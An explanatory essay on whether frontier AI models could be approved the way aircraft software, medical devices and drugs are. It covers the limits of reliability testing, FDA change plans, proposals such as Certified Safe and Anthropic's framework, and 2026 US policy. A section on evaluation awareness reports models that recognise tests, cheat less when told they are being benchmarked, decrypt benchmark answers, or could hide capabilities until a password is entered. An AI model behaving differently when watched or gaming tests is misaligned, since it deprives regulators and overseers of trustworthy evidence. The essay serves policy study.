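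Developers who follow DO-178C show that the software meets its requirements. Other engineers decide, in a separate safety analysis, whether those requirements are safe. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) put this reliance on a separate process first among their observations on the standard. The reliance matters a great deal because, according to Rushby, most errors in aircraft software come from wrong requirements.

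MCAS, for example, did what its requirements specified. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby and Holloway had both written that no fatal airline accident had been attributed to a software error. Whether that is still true depends on whether correctly following a dangerous requirement counts as a software error.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody can establish the failure rate of the most critical software just by running it. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years.

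Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a program has run for t hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of it running for a further s hours without failing at t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. For an even chance of running another billion hours without failing, the program must already have run that long without a failure.

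Confidence in software could also come from its developers' record, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such a record supports only modest claims. If a method has worked on all of n earlier projects, the estimated probability that it will work on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give about 92%.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem either, because the frequent ones show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so testers need another long run to trust it.

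Some engineers hoped to create independent backups by having separate teams write versions of the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have, partly because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. AI developers should expect the same problem when they use one model to check another trained on similar data.

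### What carries over to a chatbot

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and for which testers can run each input very quickly. Testers can show even extreme reliability in these systems within a reasonable time. If a system gets one input a month and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days.

A chatbot seems at first to qualify for the same exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a service answered a billion queries a day for three days and none of the answers did serious harm, the rule of three would put the rate of serious harm below one in a billion queries.

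But somebody has to notice the harm, and Butler and Finelli remark that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. If an automatic checker raised a false alarm on one answer in 10,000, people would have 300,000 to read. If the checker could not recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, screening billions of answers would reveal nothing about that danger.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, but users copy prompts from one another, and each message in a conversation depends on those before it. If the three billion queries came in groups of 1,000, and the queries in each group all succeeded or failed together, they would count as only three million independent trials, and the limit would rise to one in a million.

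The queries must also resemble those the chatbot will get later. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to another. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because it reused software from Ariane 4, which had followed a different flight path. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles leap days. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020. A developer that connects a tested chatbot to a bank account or a laboratory's equipment has also put it in a new setting.

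The most serious difference is that some users want the chatbot to fail. An attacker can try thousands of phrasings and then share the one that works, whereas nobody chooses the weather to produce the one combination of inputs that would crash an aircraft. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a billion queries may then happen every time an attacker wants it. Daniels and Tudor make the same point about features hidden by a malicious programmer, which can stay inactive for years until the right conditions occur.

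The more queries the chatbot answers, the lower its rate of catastrophic answers also has to be. A service with a billion queries a day answers 730 billion in two years. Keeping the chance of even one catastrophic answer in that time to about 10%, roughly what the FAA's limit implies for one type of failure over a fleet's life, would require a rate of about one in seven trillion. Testing at a billion queries a day would take about 60 years to show that rate, even if all the queries were independent and representative.

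Testing is still useful for more modest claims. To show that a chatbot gives a dangerously wrong drug dose less than once in 10,000 times, a developer needs about 30,000 realistic questions and people who can check the answers. Expert attackers can also look for weaknesses, and any they find are real. If they find none, the developer learns that any weaknesses are hard to find, but not how rare they are.

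### Why trained networks do not fit line-by-line tracing

Engineers can compensate for the limits of testing ordinary aircraft software by reading its code. A neural network has little code to read. The program that runs it is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so one query may run nearly all of it. A developer could reach full statement coverage with very few tests and learn almost nothing about how the network behaves.

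The network's behaviour depends on its weights. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that in conventional development, engineers derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and can give a reason for it. But nobody can name the requirement that any one of a trained network's thousands of weights serves, and a frontier model has far more weights. Engineers also struggle to list the ways a network could fail, because its odd behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the network alone, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft. This approach is still subject to the limits of testing, although an aircraft designer can surround the network with conventional software that overrides it.

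The roadmap separates "learned AI", which is fixed after training, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in use. A manufacturer can test learned AI before installing it, as with other software, and collect flight data to train a better version. Each new version must go through safety assurance again. Nobody can approve every version of learning AI, because it may change with each flight. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and suggests that it may need new rules, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

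By this definition, most chatbots are learned AI, since their weights stay the same between updates. But a chatbot that keeps notes about its users or searches the web can behave differently from week to week without a change to its weights. The FAA's categories don't clearly cover this case, perhaps because the FAA wrote them with aircraft equipment in mind.

Regulators can also approve software using a safety case, which does not depend on tracing. The developer argues in writing that the system is safe and attaches evidence for each step of the argument. This suits new technology better because the developer can choose whatever evidence fits. Rushby thinks a safety case can give stronger assurance than a general standard, but also reports the concern that a new and isolated argument may get less scrutiny than a standard that a whole industry has debated. After a British Nimrod military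 aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

### The FAA and EASA in 2026

The FAA has been approaching AI one project at a time, agreeing on requirements with individual companies through issue papers, which it also uses for other unusual features. Its roadmap recommends starting where a failure would do little harm, such as in small drones or less critical equipment, and moving to more critical functions as experience grows. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024), in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, concluded that the FAA already has the legal power to regulate AI in aircraft. They thought it lacked suitable procedures for software assurance and testing, and enough staff who understand AI.

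The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards general rules. It wrote specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act, and opened a consultation on them in November 2025. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write them into the rules for particular parts of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented the 2025 proposal as part of its approach.

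The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it deals with systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data. EASA postponed generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers use both to make frontier models, so the most detailed aviation proposal for AI does not yet cover the models that people want to regulate like aircraft.

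### AI medical devices

Medical regulators have approved far more AI than aviation regulators have. In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA sorts devices by risk and requires clinical evidence for the riskiest, such as heart valves. Most moderate-risk devices take a quicker route, dating from 1976, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences can't raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

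If nothing similar exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category. In 2018 the FDA did this for IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage without a specialist reading them. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with significant disease and about 90% of those without. Other companies could then seek clearance by showing that their products were similar to it.

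Clearance by similarity is fast partly because it avoids repeating old work, but small differences can add up over several generations of a product. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues studied AI devices that the FDA cleared this way between 2019 and 2021. More than a third were cleared based on their similarity to a device that used no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next.

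By January 2025 the FDA had authorised almost 1,000 devices that use AI, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025). The agency's public list passed 1,200 devices later that year. About three-quarters of them are for radiology, where a typical program checks one kind of scan for one kind of problem. Experts can say what the right answer was, so a company can measure how often its program is wrong.

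Authorisation does not guarantee that such software is safe. In *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby judged that certification seems to work for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, but "maybe not so well for medical devices". In Panama in 2000 and 2001, hospital staff using a program to plan radiation treatment entered several shielding blocks as if they were one. The program accepted this and miscalculated the treatment times. As a result, 28 patients received too much radiation, and several died. The staff had used the program in a way its developers had not prepared for, as chatbot users often do.

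### Approval of planned changes

A company that retrains its software on new data ordinarily needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance. With its application, the company submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

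Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. The company might plan to retrain it every six months on scans from additional hospitals, and to release each new version only if it finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases and raises no more false alarms than before. The FDA would review the test once instead of reviewing every version. If the company also wanted the program to look for tumours, it would normally have to apply again, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

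This works only if the company knows in advance what it wants to change and can tell when a change has gone wrong. Developers who keep using the same test cases to choose between many versions will eventually pick one that happens to suit those cases, so they need to refresh the test set or restrict access to it. A program can also get worse without any update, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* therefore recommends repeated monitoring of how AI performs at the places that use it.

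### Devices built on large language models

Large language models, which power chatbots, are harder to fit into this system. A general-purpose chatbot generally falls outside the definition of a medical device if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. Congress also exempted some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can check the basis for the advice.

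If a company sells a language model for a medical purpose, the FDA has to decide what to compare it with and how to test it. Unlike a stroke detector, which gives one of a few answers about one kind of image, a language model can receive any question, may answer the same one differently each time, and can stray into subjects the company never tested. The company may also rent the model from another developer, who can change it. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* called for special mechanisms to evaluate such models.

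In November 2024, the FDA asked its digital health advisers about devices that use generative AI, and a year later it asked them about using such devices for mental health. By then it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health, although many people were already confiding in ordinary chatbots.

### The objection from constant updates

Opponents of approval, including Castro and McLaughlin, often say that software changes too fast for it. Developers may correct an online service several times a week. Daniels and Tudor give a technical reason to take this objection seriously. A reliability figure from testing holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use. After a change, testers have to start again unless they can show that it doesn't affect the earlier results.

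The success of aircraft software may also depend on slow change. Rushby notes that new generations of aircraft appear 10 or 20 years apart, which gives committees time to revise the standards. The committees issued DO-178 in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2012. At that pace, a committee that began work on an AI standard when ChatGPT came out might not finish until the 2030s.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that the documents and outside checks DO-178C requires have helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable, and are a good model for frontier AI. Some of these requirements could carry over easily, since an AI developer can record who tested a model, which version they tested, what they found and who decided to release it, even if nobody can trace the model's weights to requirements. But the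 claim about innovation is hard to test without a comparable aviation industry that had no such rules, and Rushby sees standards as a possible barrier to new designs.

Medical devices provide better evidence against the objection. In recent years the FDA has authorised more than 200 AI devices annually, some of them with plans for later changes. It usually does not need to review a change that only strengthens a device's protection against hackers, so a company can fix a security flaw quickly. So a regulator can approve software that changes, and requiring approval does not have to delay every correction.

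They do not show that the same method would work for a frontier model. The stroke program has one purpose, and its maker can check every update against that purpose. When developers retrain a general-purpose model to improve its programming, they may also change how well it finds security flaws or how readily it complies with dangerous requests, so they would need to test much more than the ability they meant to improve.

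A regulator could still approve some changes to a frontier model in advance, such as stricter filters or corrections to factual errors, if the developer repeated an agreed set of safety tests each time. But developers build new, more capable models to do things that the old ones could not. In a medical device, such new abilities would usually take the product outside its approved plan and require a new application.

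## Proposals to approve frontier models as drugs or aircraft are approved

Over the past ten years, lawyers, researchers and eventually AI companies have proposed that developers of powerful AI should need approval. Regulators approve a medical device or a flight computer for a stated purpose, however, and a frontier model does not have one.

### From Tutt to Amodei

In 2016 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor, asked US senators for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" that would weigh risks against benefits. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also supported licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes him comparing it to requirements "common in safety-critical and other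 high-risk contexts".

More detailed proposals followed in 2023. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, suggested that governments set safety standards for frontier models and consider licensing their developers. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons from the FDA and were also interested in regulatory approval of what other companies do with a model after its release. The AI Now Institute published its study of the FDA in 2024.

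Legislators mostly chose weaker measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the modest laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why the company changed its position in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 it had expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Amodei now considers the dangers clear, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure. He proposes a system modeled on the FAA, in which developers would have to put frontier models through testing and auditing, and the government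 could block or reverse a release.

Amodei views the FDA much less favorably. In the same essay, he complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload the system with new drugs unless regulators speed up the process.

### What Anthropic would require

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

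The developer would run these tests itself and publish a summary. It would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would get access to the developer's best models and unredacted reports, then publish a review. A government agency might eventually do this work instead. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature profession of independent evaluators.

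The framework gives legislators several options for who could block a release. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One option would require the agency to go to court for any of these. Another would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk, so it could not intervene if a competent evaluator saw no serious danger, even if it disagreed.

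Anthropic's proposed options are much weaker than the aviation analogy suggests. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but none of these options requires a certificate before each release. A developer may release a model unless the agency establishes a violation. That leaves most of the burden of proof with the government, as in American drug law before 1938, although AI developers would have to produce far more evidence than drug companies did then.

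A government test before release is not necessarily stronger. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers criticised a different framework, under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model but could not block it. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such approval by default was also a weakness of the 1938 drug law. The reviewers concluded that the requirement would be effective only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up.

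### "Certified Safe", step by step

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed plan for regulating models like aircraft. It divides a model's life into five phases, and an imaginary Federal AI Administration must give its approval at the end of each one.

The developer first reports how much training compute it plans to use. Above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no model had passed when the plan appeared, the developer needs permission to train. The regulator can also bring a slightly smaller model into the process if its design is unusual.

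To get permission to train a model, the developer submits the model's design and data, a training schedule, its safety measures, and proof that the weights would be hard to steal from its data centres. It must also forecast the model's scores on particular tests at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and independent experts checks these forecasts before the regulator authorises training.

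During training, the developer tests intermediate versions against the forecasts. If a version falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its later forecasts and may also have to tighten security. The board can stop training, for example if a model already matches the best in the world when it is only a third of the way through. Developers therefore have a reason to forecast accurately, since forecasting too high means paying for security they don't need and forecasting too low risks a halt.

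To save time, the two sides would use the months of training to agree on a certification basis, which is the list of requirements the finished model must meet, and on a test for each requirement. The list would combine general rules with special conditions for new features, as in aviation. If a model turned out to be able to use the internet by itself, the regulator might add a condition that it obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

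After training, the developer runs the agreed tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests without saying beforehand which ones. If the model fails, the developer can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval for a narrower use. If the model passes, the developer receives a document stating where and how it may release the model. The developer must then keep testing, report incidents and admit inspectors, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the approval.

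| Stage | Drug | Aircraft | Frontier model in *Certified Safe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before the first danger | FDA allows tests on people | FAA allows the prototype to fly | Regulator authorises training |
| Evidence at that point | Animal or cell tests | Calculations and ground tests | Forecasts and smaller models |
| Agreed requirements | Trial plans and outcomes | Certification basis | Certification basis, written during training |
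| Main tests | Three phases of trials | Laboratory and flight tests | Developer's tests, some repeated by the regulator |
| Decision | Approval for a labelled use | Type certificate | Approval for stated kinds of release |
| Afterwards | Further studies, side-effect reports | Airworthiness directives, incident reports | Repeated tests, incident reports, inspections |

The proposed stages for approving frontier models closely match those for drugs, but the evidence available to regulators differs. Before a drug's first trial, the FDA can review how the drug itself affected animals or cells. A regulator deciding whether to authorise training would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the forecasting method may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

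The certification basis is also much harder to write for a model. The FAA has thousands of standing rules, some as precise as a minimum climb of 1.2% for a twin-engine airliner after take-off, and it needed only 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380, the largest airliner in the world. For the first frontier models, regulators would have to write nearly every requirement as a special condition. *Certified Safe* grades 12 practical problems and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on them. These include writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them.

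### Identifying the product and the firm

In the same month, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell published a more sceptical analysis. They asked which assumptions drug approval rests on and whether those assumptions hold for AI.

Drug approval assumes an identifiable product. The FDA regulates a specific molecule, and it can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all take the same one. A model is less stable because another company can retrain it, connect it to tools, or build software around it that makes it more capable. Regulators may then learn little about other versions from an accident with one of them. It is also unclear when a model counts as new if its developer trains it on much the same data as the last one.

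Someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas an unapproved drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should be required for a large training run, or even for operating a big data centre.

Definitions have improved since 2024. Anthropic's framework would require a developer to publish a new report when it releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. This sensibly treats the model and its safeguards as one product. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill dated July 2026, defines deploying a model to include offering it to others for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". But someone still has to decide which changes are material, and no definition will help a regulator track thousands of modified copies once a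 developer has published the weights.

The firms are easier to identify. Drug companies apply for patents and file applications in their own names, and regulation has made them set up departments to deal with the regulator. In 2024 the main AI developers were well known, but outsiders knew little about how they worked. Carpenter and Ezell contrast them with American banks, which were supervised by more than 60,000 government examiners.

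California, New York and Illinois have since passed disclosure laws for the largest developers, so the answer has improved for those firms, but the improvement may not last. *Certified Safe* points out that a model with 7 billion weights, released in late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If costs keep falling like this, firms too small to attract scrutiny could build dangerous models that only a few very large firms can build today.

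### Knowing what could go wrong

Regulators know which harms to look for in a new drug. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and there are standard ways to measure the damage, estimate its probability and predict what will happen to the patient. Carpenter and Ezell say AI differs in two ways. Sometimes people can list the possible harms but cannot assign probabilities to them, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. At other times they cannot list all the possible harms.

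Testers tend to look for disasters they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions, but the tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, has the same limitation.

The list has improved. Anthropic's four risks are specific enough to test for, and the danger from cyberattacks, at least, is no longer theoretical. But the terms are still loose. The Frontier Act and Anthropic's framework both define a "critical safety incident", yet the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, a reportable incident still has no settled definition.

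Estimates of probability have not improved nearly as much. The FAA requires the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to be no more than 0.0001. *Certified Safe* discusses a method that would assign a probability to each claim about a model, such as 99.7% for the claim that it does not make racist decisions, and then combine the probabilities. Even if such figures were reliable, a model with a 99.7% chance of meeting each of 100 independent requirements would have only about a 74% chance of meeting them all.

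### Seeing the tests

Drug companies cannot easily test in secret, because the FDA, hospitals, ethics committees and outside statisticians are involved, whereas an AI developer can run a test on its own computers and not disclose a result it dislikes.

A developer can also cheat in more elaborate ways. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in ordinary driving. It gave regulators technical-sounding excuses until an employee defied instructions and told them the truth in 2015. *Certified Safe* warns that an AI model could similarly be made to seem less capable than it is until someone enters a password. Its remedies include secret repeat tests, checks that the developer releases the same model that was tested, and protection for whistleblowers.

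Developers now publish much more about their tests, so outsiders usually know that a test took place, but they may still be unable to tell what it showed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) found that the report on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model gave a confusing and incomplete account of how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

### When a model recognises the test

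Testers have to keep a frontier model from recognizing that it is being tested, which is probably the greatest obstacle to copying either approval system. Researchers in a drug trial may have to keep patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug, but the drug itself cannot detect the trial. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a model can acquire this ability without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model began to reason about tests after training meant only to make it more capable.

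Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

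Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

Recognising a test would be harmless if models behaved the same way regardless, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. According to cheema, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

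*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Fable 5.2. Given a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a regulator that tolerated cheating in up to 10% of attempts would approve or reject Fable 5.2 depending on whether the test included that line.

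In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the purpose of the test improved its results, and misstating the purpose made them worse. So a model may fail a safety test because it misunderstands what the testers want.

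*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, shows how both effects can occur together. One Chinese model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of its other runs. In another run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that it should perhaps refuse a hazardous instruction, but it complied after deciding that the testers probably wanted it to. Overall, the study found no systematic effect on outcomes.

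If recognition always made models look, say, a third safer than they are, a regulator could correct for it. But the error can go either way and varies from model to model, so there is no standard correction. Repeating a misleading test, even 30,000 times, makes the result more precise but does not remove the error.

In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of danger and a developer that trained every model that passed, waiting for a test was worthwhile only if the test caught at least about 60% of dangerous models. A test that normally catches 90% would fall below that if about a third of the dangerous models it would otherwise catch recognised the test and behaved well.

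Tests of ability are somewhat more reliable than tests of behaviour. If a model designs a working cyberattack, it has that ability, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Failure is less informative, since a model may hold back. High scores can also mislead. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, given difficult web searches, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

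Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the problem. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, and that rankings could change depending on which model produced the records of real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of test awareness measured.

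The most promising remedy is to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a release has no record of the model's real use. It could rely on records from an older model, which may behave differently, or first allow a limited release, as drug regulators do with early trials. A limited release would produce evidence about everyday failures, but it would be a risky way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

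### Hidden training and enforcement

Selling an unapproved medicine widely is difficult because doctors, pharmacists and insurers would notice. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide, since it takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. *Certified Safe* therefore considers secret training a minor problem, relying partly on a 2023 executive order that made owners report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Even at full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would need nearly 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which made secret training harder for American regulators to detect.

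Secret use is harder to detect. After a supervised training run, a developer could copy the model and let its own engineers use it before anyone had approved it. This becomes more tempting the closer a company believes it is to an enormously valuable system. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on models they use internally if these are substantially riskier than the ones they sell, but it would depend heavily on honest reporting and on employees who speak up.

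A regulator that discovers a violation still needs leverage over the firm. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will decide whether to approve the next one. AI developers replace their models even faster, and *Certified Safe* expects the same incentive to work on them. The incentive would be weaker for a company that thought its next model might be the last one that mattered.

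Foreign developers are the bigger gap. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs, because a harmful drug approved abroad mostly injures people there, whereas a model trained anywhere can cause harm everywhere. They find it encouraging that European drug regulators, once laxer than the FDA, raised their own standards instead of lowering American ones. Many observers now consider the European regulators stricter.

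### Whether approval protects incumbents

When Amodei's essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Critics had reacted similarly to Altman's support for licensing in 2023.

The suspicion has a sound economic basis. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $40 million would spend half. An established firm also has a record with the regulator, and Carpenter and Ezell note that a good reputation can make approval more likely and faster. They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them all, which would give the regulator its own reason to be comfortable with an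 oligopoly.

Anthropic's main answer is its thresholds. The company with $40 million in revenue would be exempt unless it spent over $1 billion a year on research and development. The same $20 million would be 4% of revenue for a company that had just passed $500 million. Anthropic itself would have to follow the rules. The framework also proposes that the agency treat equally capable models alike, that developers be able to appeal to a court, and that highly rated evaluators be assigned at random so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller firms, and *Certified Safe* describes the burden on them as readily solvable.

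These replies address the cost to small firms better than the advantage Anthropic would gain over its larger rivals. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it could obey an order to restrict a model already in use, while a competitor that had published its weights could not. There is a good safety reason to treat private and published weights differently, but the rule would also benefit Anthropic's business.

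Exempting small firms also carries a risk, because a developer's low revenue does not make its model safer. If training becomes cheaper, exempt newcomers might one day build dangerous models. The more the rules exempt small firms to protect competition, the more they rely on dangerous models remaining expensive to train. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem by suggesting that legislators may later need a threshold based on what models can do.

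Self-interest is a reason to read the details of a proposal closely, but it is a weak argument against approval itself, because Marcus, Tutt and the AI Now Institute had no frontier model to protect.

### Learning by trial

Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for approving frontier models might not exist yet. They thought the worst obstacles were enforcement and the lack of anything like the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators work with. They did not think these obstacles were permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, with help from advances in statistics and pharmacology. Lighter rules for AI, such as incident reports and disclosure, could supply similar lessons.

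Carpenter and Ezell also see a serious problem with this approach. Congress was able to pass a better law after the sulfanilamide disaster, but the first AI disaster might be so bad that there would be no way to recover and apply the lesson. The most catastrophic risks may therefore call for stricter rules from the start. They add that merely imagining the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive response available. Others make much the same objection to maximin.

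Amodei also favours tightening the rules gradually. He accepts that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need harsher measures, but he advises against adopting them before that danger appears. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which have so far given some warning. The same approach works for loss of control only if the first clear sign of danger comes early enough, and is small enough, for governments to act on it.

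## The US government's attempts to review models before release in 2026

No federal law required anyone to approve an AI model in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

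CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and also showed it first to a chosen group. Both companies took these precautions voluntarily, and another developer with an equally capable model could have released it to everyone.

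### A drug-style proposal becomes a voluntary order

On 6 May, Kevin Hassett said that models should be "proven safe" like drugs. The White House was then studying an order to create such a process, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, Hassett's standard is a strong form of the precautionary principle.

The White House soon retreated. A leaked draft order merely invited developers to give the government 90 days of access to their most capable models before launch. Officials asked company heads to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but President Trump called it off that day, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to him in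 the preceding hours. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, so it could hardly have blocked anything, but Sacks had told a colleague he worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

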